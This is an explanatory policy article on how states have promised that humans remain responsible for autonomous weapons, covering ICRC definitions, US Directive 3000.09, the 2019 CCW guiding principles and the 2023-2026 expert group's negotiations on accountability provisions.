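# Human responsibility in autonomous weapons policy: what states have promised and what keeping the promise requires

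## Autonomous weapons and the idea of retained human responsibility

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by a human operator. Navies have long used such weapons to shoot down incoming missiles, and some armed forces now have others that search a wide area for something to attack. Governments disagree about whether new law is needed for these weapons, but most use similar language to promise that humans, not machines, remain responsible for what the weapons do. That promise appears in the eleven guiding principles that a United Nations expert group adopted in 2019, in later diplomatic texts and in several national policies. The underlying idea is that a commander who lets a machine choose a target still has the duty that comes with choosing it.

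### What makes a weapon autonomous

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon by its function, as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has switched it on. Crude and advanced models work the same way. Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. The weapon compares the measurement with a stored description of a kind of target, which the ICRC calls a target profile, and strikes if the two match. Artificial intelligence can do the matching, but so can much simpler technology, and the ICRC counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons.

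The older standard example is the close-in defence gun on a warship. Its radar detects a fast object approaching the ship, its computer compares the object's speed and course with those of an attacking missile, and the gun fires if they match. A missile flying near the speed of sound covers five kilometres in about fifteen seconds, so a crew that had to approve every burst would often approve it too late. Sailors therefore let the gun fire by itself when they expect an attack, and stand ready to stop it.

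The loitering munition, a more recent weapon, is a small aircraft carrying a warhead. It circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into it. In many models an operator watches a video feed and picks the target. Others search for a target signature, such as that of an air-defence radar, and attack a match. Only these count as autonomous. While the gun defends its own ship against objects that are hardly ever civilian, an autonomous munition may search for hours over ground that its operator may not be able to see.

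The definition excludes a drone whose pilot chooses the target from a distance, as the Turkish outlet Anews pointed out in an explainer of November 2026. It also excludes a weapon that only steers itself. The ICRC also sets aside decision support systems, which are software tools that help a human decide on an attack.

The difficult distinction is between choosing a target and choosing a kind of target. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if an operator has selected the individual target or a "specific target group", for instance one particular formation of enemy tanks. A weapon instructed to attack any tank of a certain model is not semi-autonomous, because the weapon then selects which tank to attack.

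The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) made much the same distinction in September 2026. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. According to the unofficial United Nations transcript of the session, the chair explained that a system falls within the group's description if it determines what to strike within a category of targets, as opposed to striking a formation that the attacking personnel have identified. He added that the test is what a system can do. The group had considered wording about a system's design purpose or primary function but did not adopt it. On that reading, a munition with an autonomous mode is an autonomous weapon even when its crew leaves the mode off.

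A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each engagement, and a human on the loop if it engages by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for the US Congress, uses "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised autonomous weapons, and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones. A ship's gun that fires by itself while a sailor supervises has a human on the loop, but it is still an autonomous weapon.

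Phrases such as "human in the loop" are commentators' terms more than legal ones. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the Pentagon reissued its directive in 2023, corrected a common belief that American weapons must have a human in the loop. The phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. The department asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows a commander to exercise that judgment well before the weapon fires.

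### What the law asks of people, and why autonomy strains it

Most of the argument relies on three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to protect civilians by checking the target, choosing the weapon and timing carefully, and calling off the attack if the facts change.

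It is hard to see how a sensor could settle these questions alone. Judging whether harm is "excessive", for example, means weighing lives against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. The ICRC's view is that the rules presuppose human judgement about the particular situation. The people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and they cannot delegate that judgement to a machine process. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December version of the expert group's working draft, delegates provisionally accepted that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict (which can include rebel armies) and individuals, "not on machines".

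Legally, the idea that humans retain responsibility is close to trivial, since nobody proposes to hold a weapon legally responsible. It is harder to see how a person can perform the duty when the weapon makes the final choice. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, ICRC policy adviser Neil Davison states the worry behind most of the policies, which is that the person who activates the weapon does not know specifically who or what it will strike, or precisely where or when.

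A commander who fires an ordinary guided missile judges one attack on one target, but the ICRC argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance every strike it might make, throughout the area and time in which it is active. That judgment must account for foreseeable changes between activation and impact.

A commander might release the munition that hunts air-defence radars over empty desert, for twenty minutes, after scouts have found a single enemy battery there. She would have few possible outcomes to consider. If she released the same munition, with the same target profile, for six hours over a coastal district with a port, a civil airfield and moving traffic, there would be more outcomes than anyone could list, and no human could do the legal assessment. This is why the ICRC wants strict limits on area, duration and type of target.

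The type of target also affects how much an attacker can know in advance. A warship or a military radar is a military objective by nature, so an attacker who knows that nothing else can match the target profile knows a good deal about what the weapon will hit. A lorry or a house becomes a military objective only through its purpose or use, and the ICRC doubts that a generalised profile can pick up the contextual cues that reveal this. People are harder still to assess in advance, because a soldier who surrenders or is wounded gains protection at once, possibly after the weapon's operator has stopped watching.

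The American government, by contrast, argued in a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service that automated functions can let weapons strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk of harm to civilians. The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because a munition may hit whatever matches its target profile more precisely than any gunner could and still hit the airfield's radar.

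According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and a human operator supervises almost all of the weapons in real time. The ICRC is worried about a trend towards swarms, looser limits on places and targets, and machine learning that lets a weapon's behaviour change after activation. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far this trend has gone because, as Anews observed, public information does not always reveal how much a human took part in a given attack.

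### Responsibility and accountability

Policy texts often put "responsible" and "accountable" side by side, as the expert group's delegates did in their December 2025 draft, but the terms have different meanings. Responsibility is a duty for a decision and its results, before and after the event. Accountability means that somebody makes the responsible person answer for them, through explanation, discipline, prosecution or another consequence.

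Suppose the commander approves the six-hour mission over the coastal district, and the munition destroys the civil airfield's radar and kills two technicians. She is responsible because she chose the weapon, the area and the duration. But she may never have to answer for it if the munition kept no record of what it detected, her superiors open no inquiry, or the inquiry ends with a finding of "technical malfunction". Conversely, an operator with a few seconds and a confusing screen may be disciplined for failing to stop an attack that he had no fair chance to judge.

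A declaration that humans remain responsible therefore promises less than it may seem to, because under existing law they already are responsible for the use of every weapon. Accountability in practice depends on records, investigators and courts, and a state can make the declaration without providing any of them. The ICRC's legal paper leaves out accountability as a separate set of problems. Campaigners treat the erosion of accountability as one of the main dangers. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations list it alongside unlawful killings and indiscriminate attacks.

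### The kinds of text, and whom each one binds

States have made their promises in texts of very different force, though the wording is often nearly the same.

| Kind of text | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The CCW and its protocols; Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions | The states that have joined it, as law |
| Consensus report | The expert group's report of September 2026 | Nobody, as new law; it records what every delegation could accept |
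| Political declaration | The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) | The endorsing states, as a political promise |
| Ministry directive | Directive 3000.09 | The ministry that issued it, including its armed forces |
| Doctrine | Joint and service manuals | Military personnel, as official guidance on how to operate |

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its rules on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols. Campaigners want a new protocol on autonomous weapons because it would be binding, but the parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block it. At their Review Conference in November 2026, the parties gave the expert group two more years and, as Anews reported, left undecided whether the eventual instrument will be binding.

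The expert group's report is weaker than its reception might suggest. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, reported that 128 countries backed the agreed text. But at a preparatory meeting a week later, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the chair described a set of elements "without prejudging its nature" and asked the conference to consider and endorse them.

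Türkiye's delegate was more explicit, telling the expert group that the elements create no new legal obligations and that the word "must" in the text only reflects duties each state already has. This affects legal reviews, the checks a state makes before adopting a weapon. Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign coalition, calls these reviews a legal obligation under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which is correct for parties to the protocol. Türkiye is not a party, and its delegate said it would conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations. The delegate also refused to treat the agreed wording as settled customary law, the unwritten law that can bind states whatever treaties they have joined.

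A political declaration is an even weaker commitment. The US State Department issued one in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by late November 2024. A government that ignores its endorsement may lose credibility, but it does not violate a treaty.

Directive 3000.09 applies throughout the Department of Defense but not outside it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones. The department can also change the directive on its own authority. Congress requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change, but this does not give them a veto. Within the department, however, a directive may shape daily work more than a treaty does, because it names the officials who must approve a weapon. It can also turn less binding texts into firmer requirements. For example,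 the department instructs its combatant commanders to use autonomous weapons in a manner consistent with their training and doctrine.

### The tasks that follow from the promise

A defence ministry that wants to buy the radar-hunting munition and keep its word would first state the principle that people stay responsible for the weapon's use. That is easy to do and leaves the design open. The ministry must then choose a standard of human involvement, such as the American one or the "context-appropriate human judgement and control" of the expert group's drafts. That choice shapes how freely the munition may pick among targets, and within what limits.

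Next, lawyers review whether soldiers could use the munition lawfully, and engineers test whether it behaves as its maker claims. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, places legal review at the procurement stage in a notice for a briefing by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. At that stage, the ministry also specifies how people and machine will interact. If the munition passes, someone must still authorise each use. The ministry must decide which rank can do so, and the authorising commander has to set the area, the duration and the permitted targets. Before the weapon goes into the field, the ministry has to train both the commander and the operator in what it can and cannot recognise, because neither can do their part well without that knowledge.

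When a strike goes wrong, investigators have to reconstruct what the munition detected, what its operator saw and what the commander knew when she approved the mission. They can do so only if the munition stored or transmitted its sensor data before it destroyed itself. The ministry has to require this in the purchase contract, possibly years before the first launch.

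## The 2019 guiding principles of the UN expert group

At its first session, in November 2017, the expert group concluded that responsibility for deploying a new weapon in armed conflict remains with states, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an online summary of the group's reports. A year later the delegates wrote of "human responsibility" instead, but did not specify which humans were responsible.

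### From ten possible principles to eleven

The new wording came out of the August 2018 session, which ran eight hours over time. Many states wanted a treaty or a political declaration. According to ICT4Peace (2018), a foundation that took part in the talks, the group rejected both and kept its existing mandate. The delegates did agree on ten "possible guiding principles", printed in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). They affirmed these "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so a government could accept the list without giving up its position on a treaty.

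The expert group had not settled how to describe the human role. Its chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, listed terms for further discussion that could be combined into 192 phrases: four verbs, such as "maintaining"; six qualifiers, such as "meaningful" and "appropriate"; and eight nouns, including "control", "judgment" and "responsibility".

In 2019 the group dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle, on human-machine interaction. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, link the addition to growing attention to human control. Most states used the term "human control", but the Australian and American delegations objected that people could read "control" in different and even contradictory ways. At American insistence, the group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report and used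 "human-machine interaction" as the overarching term. Brazil and Costa Rica criticised the removal.

The CCW's parties endorsed the eleven principles at their annual meeting in November 2019 and annexed them to the United Nations' *Final report* (2019). The new principle became (c), which moved the later ones down a letter. The accountability principle is (c) in the 2018 report and (d) in the 2019 one, so a citation by letter is ambiguous without the year.

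| Principle (2019) | Subject | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | IHL and all weapons, including potential autonomous ones | "continues to apply fully" |
| (b) | Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons | "must be retained" |
| (c) | Human-machine interaction and lawful use | "should ensure" |
| (d) | Accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons | "must be ensured" |
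| (e) | Determining whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use | "must be made" |
| (f) | Security, hacking, terrorist acquisition and proliferation | "should be considered" |
| (g) | Risk assessment and mitigation | "should be part of" |
| (h) | Using the technology to uphold compliance with IHL | "consideration should be given" |
| (i) | Treating the technology as a person when making policy | "should not be anthropomorphized" |
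| (j) | Peaceful uses of autonomous technology | "should not hamper" |
| (k) | The CCW as a place to deal with the issue | "offers an appropriate framework" |

Only principles (b), (d) and (e) contain a "must", and the delegates wrote all three in the passive voice, without naming who has to act. Anyone who turns these principles into a national rule has to add who must act.

### What principle (b) retains

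Under principle (b), "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". The delegates reasoned that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and added that this should be considered across a weapon's entire life cycle.

The meaning of "responsibility" is unclear here. Human Rights Watch (2019) pointed out to the group that the word meant legal responsibility in the principle on accountability, but in this principle it meant what many in the room called human control. The two don't always go together. The commander who sends the radar-hunting munition over the coastal district for six hours, for example, keeps her legal responsibility but has very little control.

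The delegates also did not specify whose responsibility they meant. Another of the group's 2019 conclusions was that "States, parties to armed conflict, and individuals" remain responsible for their own obligations, but it did not divide responsibility for a particular strike among them. The division matters because a state can owe compensation, while an officer can go to prison.

Principle (b) also leaves unclear which decisions count. It covers decisions on the use of "weapons systems", while elsewhere in the 2018 report the delegates wrote of decisions on the use of "force". The commander makes one decision to use the munition, which may then use force in five places. If each strike is a separate decision, a human must be responsible for choices that no human made. If only the release counts, (b) adds nothing to the responsibility that any commander already accepts.

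Principle (i) makes this harder. *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), written by Richard Moyes for the British organisation Article 36, notes that even opponents of autonomous weapons sometimes treat them as persons. For instance, they complain that a weapon cannot apply the rule of proportionality, when applying it was always a human's job. But if a weapon decides nothing, every decision is already a human one, and it is unclear what principle (b) protects against. The best solution is probably to treat the weapon's release as a decision that covers every strike it could foreseeably lead to, which is close to the ICRC's view of what the commander must judge.

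The life-cycle sentence also covers people who never come near a battlefield. In 2018 the group considered six stages at which people interact with a weapon: political direction before development, research, testing, deployment and training, use, and assessment afterwards. Some delegations held that spreading human control over these stages does not dilute responsibility, because accountability applies at every stage. Moyes feared the opposite, that responsibility and accountability could become so widely distributed "that neither really fall anywhere at all", and he saw British and Australian working papers moving in that direction. Judging by the wording of (b), his worry seems well founded, since nothing in it stops a designer from blaming the tester, or the tester from blaming the commander.

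The word "since" makes a claim about accountability the reason for a demand about responsibility. Dominique Lambert of the University of Namur had told the group in April 2018 that nobody can hold a machine accountable or penalise it. This is true under present law, although a legislature could in theory give machines some kind of legal personality, as legislatures have done for companies. The moral version of the claim does not depend on legislation, because a munition cannot understand a charge and punishing it would be pointless under any statute.

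Both readings imply only that either a human answers for the strike or nobody does. To conclude that a human must answer, we also need the premise that somebody always must. The delegates came closest to stating that premise in principle (d).

### Existing law or a new duty

If (b) only describes existing law, no state can breach it separately. A ministry could send the munition over the port for six hours and still satisfy (b), because the law would hold the state or the commander responsible afterwards, however little she knew beforehand. The release might well violate the rule of precautions, but that would be a violation of IHL, and (b) would not have helped to identify it.

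The American delegation took a similar position. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the expert group, it argued that work on how IHL applies is critical to implementing several of the other principles, including (b) to (e). Australia, Israel and Russia also held in 2019 that IHL needs no addition for these weapons. All four governments joined the consensus on (b), which they would probably not have done if they had thought it created a new obligation.

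If "retained" implies that people can lose responsibility in practice and that states must prevent this, states would have to act mostly before the launch. A state would have to limit the area, duration and targets to what a commander can judge, give her the information to judge them, and perhaps refuse to buy a weapon that makes such judgment impossible. The 2018 report offers some support for this reading. After repeating that human responsibility must be retained, the delegates wrote that this "could extend to intervention in the operation of a weapon", where feasible and where compliance with IHL requires it. If responsibility were only a legal status, it is hard to see how it could extend to intervention.

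One delegation described to the group an anti-tank artillery round that would be assessed differently under the two readings. The round carries two munitions, each of which scans an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors. A munition attacks if it detects a target and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can call off a munition after its release. The round had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states.

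If (b) describes existing law, it adds nothing to those reviews. If it creates a new duty, the reviewers would also have to ask whether choosing a 200-metre circle lets the gunner take real responsibility for what happens inside it. It probably does if scouts have seen tanks there. The same sensors would be much harder to approve on an aircraft that circles over a coast road for hours.

Legally, it is safer to read principle (b) as a description of existing law than as a new duty, given the "without prejudice" clause and which governments agreed to the text. But a minister who cites (b) as evidence of restraint is treating it as a new duty, since existing law would bind her government anyway.

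### Interaction, command and legal review

Principle (c) leaves open how much control responsibility requires. The delegates wrote only that human-machine interaction should ensure lawful use, that it may occur at various stages of a weapon's life, and that its quality and extent depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. Moyes called it a useful "placeholder" and noted that "operational context" could mean one particular operation or something as broad as use at sea.

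The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) shows the underlying disagreement. One view was that human judgement has to come reasonably close in time to the attack. Several delegations thought control depended on being able to intervene after activation, while others replied that every weapon reaches a point when nobody can intervene. Principle (c) is compatible with all these positions.

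Principle (d) requires accountability for developing, deploying and using weapons, and the only means it mentions is "a responsible chain of human command and control". A chain of command includes the commander and the operator but not an engineer at a private manufacturer, although (d) also covers development.

In 2019 the delegates were divided over whether autonomy could open an "accountability gap", in which nobody answers for a violation. Moyes reads principle (d) as partly answering this concern, because it places the fault for any gap in how people have organised command and not in the technology. He thinks the principle misses a different problem. An institution may authorise a weapon to act so widely that a commander could not reasonably be responsible for the results, yet the chain of command still makes her answerable for them. Principle (d) would be satisfied even if she were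 merely a convenient person to blame.

Principle (e) largely repeats the duty of legal review in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Moyes argues that its opening words, "In accordance with States' obligations", avoid any suggestion that the whole duty binds states outside the protocol as customary law. Under (e), a reviewer must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The reviewer need not consider whether the commander will understand what she is releasing, unless an existing rule makes that a condition of lawful use.

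### What states answered in 2020

In 2020 the group's new chair, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, asked governments for papers on "operationalization of the guiding principles at the national level" (quoted in Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2020). Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists commentaries from 24 individual states, including China, Russia, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States, as well as a joint commentary by nine governments.

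The U.S. government's *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) calls the eleven principles a "cohesive framework" that can guide both the group's talks and states' development and use of autonomous weapons. The American delegation saw the remaining work as mainly clarifying the law. In *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020), it told the group it was not persuaded that a new treaty was necessary, because IHL already provided a "robust and coherent framework".

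Australia also submitted a commentary, but it had described its domestic practice in a working paper the year before. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin summarise this "system of control" as arrangements meant to keep humans directing military processes and capabilities through design, development, training and use, in compliance with international and domestic law. This is closer to what Kārkliņš asked for, since it concerns what a government does. Moyes criticised this approach, arguing that a state can assert that each of its mechanisms is effective without saying how much control a person has over a given attack.

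In response to the request, Brazil joined the nine-state commentary and also submitted a roadmap for putting the principles into practice and a paper proposing working definitions of human control. The roadmap was addressed to the expert group, not to Brazil's own armed forces. Brazil's delegation had warned in 2019 that autonomous weapons could dilute the concept of accountability itself, which may explain why it wanted the central term defined.

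The three governments accepted the same principles but disagreed about what was missing. The United States saw a need for a shared understanding of existing law, and Brazil for an agreed meaning of human control. Australia pointed to procedures it already had. Kārkliņš collected the points that recurred in the commentaries, and SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute, reports six. One was that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. Another was that states still had to work out the type and extent of human involvement, which principle (c) had left undecided. Several other states told the September 2020 session that the principles were insufficient on their own, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

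### Legal status and what the principles leave open

The CCW's parties endorsed the principles in the report of an annual meeting, not in a protocol. Disregarding principle (b) is therefore not in itself a treaty violation, though it may violate the law that (b) restates. The parties also allowed the expert group to "further develop and elaborate" the principles, which suggests that they did not consider the text finished.

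France and Germany attached the eleven guiding principles to a declaration by the Alliance for Multilateralism, a grouping of states, and called for them to be applied worldwide. Moyes observed that this let the two governments argue that they had delivered the political declaration they had promised, although the content of the principles had not changed. Some critics regard the principles as empty, and even a sympathetic official would have trouble applying them as they stand.

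A defence ministry about to buy the radar-hunting munition would find no standard in the annex for how much human control is enough, no rank or office that has to approve a launch, and no procedure for training operators, keeping records or opening an inquiry. Principle (e) calls for a determination on legality but does not specify who makes it, when, or on what evidence.

The chair's summary of the 2020 talks came closer to a standard. It listed, as a possible element for consensus, that states shall ensure that an operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context, including through constraints on the weapon. The delegates could not agree on a report, and the proposal stayed in the chair's summary. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) records that the group has had a mandate since 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument, "building upon the recommendations and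 conclusions of the Group".

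## The accountability provisions negotiated from 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, the CCW's parties gave the expert group a more ambitious mandate than its earlier ones. The group had to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in the wording of the United Nations (2026) agenda for its final sessions, and report to the Review Conference at the end of 2026. The instrument could be a binding protocol, a political declaration or something in between. Because the mandate left this open, governments that wanted a treaty and those that opposed one could work on the same text.

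### How the rolling text grew

The group's earlier mandates had been much shorter. Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, notes that the group had never before had a three-year mandate and that the parties hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. It finished on the last evening of its last session, 4 September 2026.

Some delegates had bad memories of the previous round. Pakistan's representative recalled a night in 2023 when the group was still sitting at one or two in the morning, and "we ended up deleting almost everything from the report", according to a United Nations (2026) transcript of the March 2026 session. (The UN makes these transcripts with speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so the wording of any quotation from them is approximate.)

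To avoid a repeat, in den Bosch put forward a draft, known as the rolling text, at the second session of 2024 and kept revising it as governments commented. Its five sections, or "boxes", dealt with what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), which law applies, what that law prohibits and what humans must control, what states should do before deployment, and who is responsible and accountable. After that session, Varella (2024) wrote in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3* that the group "couldn't be further away from agreeing to a meaningful outcome".

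The accountability section, Box V, seems to have been less disputed than the rest. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists full versions of the rolling text from November 2024 and May 2025, and separate revisions of Boxes I, II and III from the March and September 2025 sessions, but no separate revision of Box V. Delegates spent their time on the definition and the human role. According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 version already treated human control and judgement as essential to the use and effects of these weapons. By September 2025 the phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and delegations were arguing about what it meant.

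The 18 December 2025 version recorded provisional consensus on a complete set of paragraphs, on the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". That condition became important in September 2026.

### Five paragraphs and their verbs

The verbs in Box V are worth reading closely, because diplomats choose them to mark how much a state is promising. This is how the GGE on LAWS had them in December 2025:

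| Paragraph of Box V | Subject | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who is responsible and accountable | "remain" |
| 2 | Individual accountability, including through a human chain of command | "must ensure" |
| 3 | Interfaces, guidance and training | "should provide" |
| 4 | Preventing and suppressing violations | "must take all appropriate steps" |
| 5 | Investigating, reporting and acting on incidents | "must ensure" |

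Only paragraph 3 deals with equipping and preparing people before a strike, and it has the weakest verb. The other boxes follow much the same pattern. Human judgement and control "is needed", but states "should" take the measures to achieve it. "Should" also governs all the measures in Box IV, which include legal reviews, testing, training and steps against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Paragraph 5 is the exception, because the delegates used "must" for an investigation mechanism, which is a practical measure.

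The operator's state must ensure that individuals are accountable, but giving him an interface he can understand is only a recommendation. If he fails to stop the munition because the screen confused him, he can be disciplined under the firmer commitment.

### "Their decisions"

In 2019 the delegates wrote that human responsibility "must be retained". In paragraph 1 of the new Box V, states, parties to armed conflict and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" under applicable international law "for their decisions with regard to LAWS". The reason given is almost the same as in 2019, that nobody can transfer responsibility or accountability to a machine.

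The new sentence has the clear advantage of naming who is responsible. But "remain" only describes where responsibility lies. Under the 2019 wording, a critic could at least argue that a ministry had failed to retain responsibility if it bought a weapon that no commander could understand. The ministry can now answer that responsibility remains where it always was, whatever it buys.

The phrase "their decisions" causes a harder problem. When the munition destroys a civil airfield's radar six hours into a mission over a coastal district, the commander has decided where to release it, how long it can operate, and which target profile it uses. Neither she nor anyone else has decided to attack that radar. Read literally, paragraph 1 therefore makes her responsible for the release but leaves nobody responsible for the choice of target.

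Under Box I, a weapon still counts as a LAWS if a human set the target parameters, so whenever such a weapon works as described, the list of human decisions does not include the choice of the particular target.

The American delegation answered this in *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), telling the group that machines "are not intervening moral agents" and that people do not escape responsibility for their decisions by using a weapon with autonomous functions. If the munition is not an agent, no other agent stands between the commander's decision to release it and the strike, so she is responsible for the strike as a gunner is for where his shell lands. That is probably the best reading of paragraph 1. It works well for strikes she could have foreseen, such as one on a military radar that turned out to stand next to a house, but less well when the mission was so long or covered so wide an area that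 she could foresee very little. In that case, the more natural complaint is that she should never have released the weapon, and paragraph 1 offers no standard for judging that.

Two delegations came close to raising this problem on 31 August 2026, while debating which weapons to leave out of the description. The chair's draft excluded cases in which a human had chosen the target or a "specific group of targets". Bangladesh wanted "a group of specific targets" instead, so that a human would have picked each one. "Human control should not end with defining a category of targets", its delegate said, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. Ireland worried about cases in which a human does choose the target, but the operator's assessment of it degrades the longer the system operates and the further it travels. Ireland saw this as a significant concern for accountability.

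According to the United Nations transcript, the chair kept his own word order on the understanding that the attacking personnel must have determined the group themselves. This does not resolve the problem Ireland raised of an out-of-date assessment, because the personnel may have determined the group hours before the strike.

### Making someone answer

Paragraph 2 of the December draft requires states to ensure individual accountability "for the means or methods of warfare" involving these weapons, in accordance with their IHL obligations. States must do this partly by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the debate, Ukraine's delegate found the accountability wording loose and proposed accountability for the *use* of means and methods. This small correction reflects the fact that people are usually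 held accountable for what they did with a weapon rather than for the weapon itself. Ukraine considered adding development and acquisition, then decided that the paragraph on legal reviews already covered them.

Belgium's delegate had taken a wider view in March, saying that commanders need a clear framework "because they will be held accountable if something goes wrong", and that developers and manufacturers will also have to answer because people expect due diligence from private companies. Paragraph 2 would not make those companies answerable, because a chain of command ends inside the armed forces and the draft has no equivalent for suppliers.

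Campaigners were more concerned with what accountability depends on. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed paragraph 1 but argued that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. Peru made a similar but milder point, calling the chain of command "very closely connected" to the provisions on judgement and control. If they are right, the accountability provisions in Box V cannot be stronger than the control provisions in Box III.

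Paragraph 3 says states should provide understandable interfaces, guidance consistent with IHL, and training in both the guidance and the weapon's limits, in order "to promote human responsibility and accountability" and to reduce unintended engagements. By stating this purpose, the delegates in effect admit that a person's ability to bear responsibility depends partly on what the state gives him, which makes it harder to justify saying only that states "should" provide these things.

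The last two paragraphs require states to take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations where the violators or the territory fall under their jurisdiction. States must also have effective internal mechanisms for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents that may involve violations of IHL. Ukraine argued that both duties restate customary law and that the duty to suppress violations "does not lie exclusively within the internal jurisdiction of the state". Peru could have accepted a broader text without the word "internal". Mozambique wanted each state to decide on implementation within its own legal framework.

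The drafting moved towards Mozambique's position. In den Bosch first clarified that the mechanisms relate to a state's own use of the weapons and not to incidents involving other states, according to the United Nations transcript. On 3 September he told the group that he had amended both paragraphs to reflect "varying national obligations" and had cut the one on investigations down to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". A state would therefore investigate its own strikes, using procedures it chose. Many armed forces already do this, and victims in another country would gain no way of starting an inquiry.

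### What judgement and control consist of

Under Box III, context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law, particularly IHL. This makes control a means to lawful use, so a government that could show lawful results with very little human control could argue that very little was needed. The term "context-appropriate" would support that argument.

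The December draft lists measures that states should take, including having a human within a responsible chain of command assess the legal obligations, in particular the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets. The delegates did not specify when this should happen, so a commander's assessment before launch would count, and the draft does not call for a second one when the weapon detects a possible target.

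Under the draft, states should also ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements it can undertake by itself. The radar-hunting munition, for example, might be limited to a single strike on an air-defence radar, within twenty minutes and one stretch of desert. The draft contains no figures, so the strictness of these limits depends largely on what a state considers "adequately" anticipated. A separate measure would have states keep the weapons within a defined perimeter and use them only against "military objects".

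The measure on deactivation makes a human power to stop the weapon optional. States should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The anti-tank artillery round from the group's earlier talks would meet this measure because its munitions can destroy themselves, although nobody can call them back. Finally, the system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly, including by learning while in use, without human intervention.

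The December draft also contains a firmer rule, which prohibits the use of LAWS if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects in an attack to the extent that IHL requires in the situation. The six-hour mission over the port and the airfield would probably breach it. This is the provision in Box III most useful to a lawyer, but it depends on existing law, so a government that interprets IHL permissively will interpret the prohibition the same way.

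On 1 September 2026 Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch urged the delegates to keep this part of the text. She also asked them to link the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control" (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). She does not seem to have succeeded. A week later both the chair and the American delegate spoke of "control and human judgment", which leaves open whether the control has to be human. The adjective matters because software can also exercise control. Italy's delegate, however, still described the agreed concept as human judgement and control, which people may exercise "directly or indirectly".

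### The last two days

The December draft had stated that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that they cannot use in compliance with IHL. On 3 September, In den Bosch explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He therefore removed the paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted this. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for moving forward and warned against further dilution.

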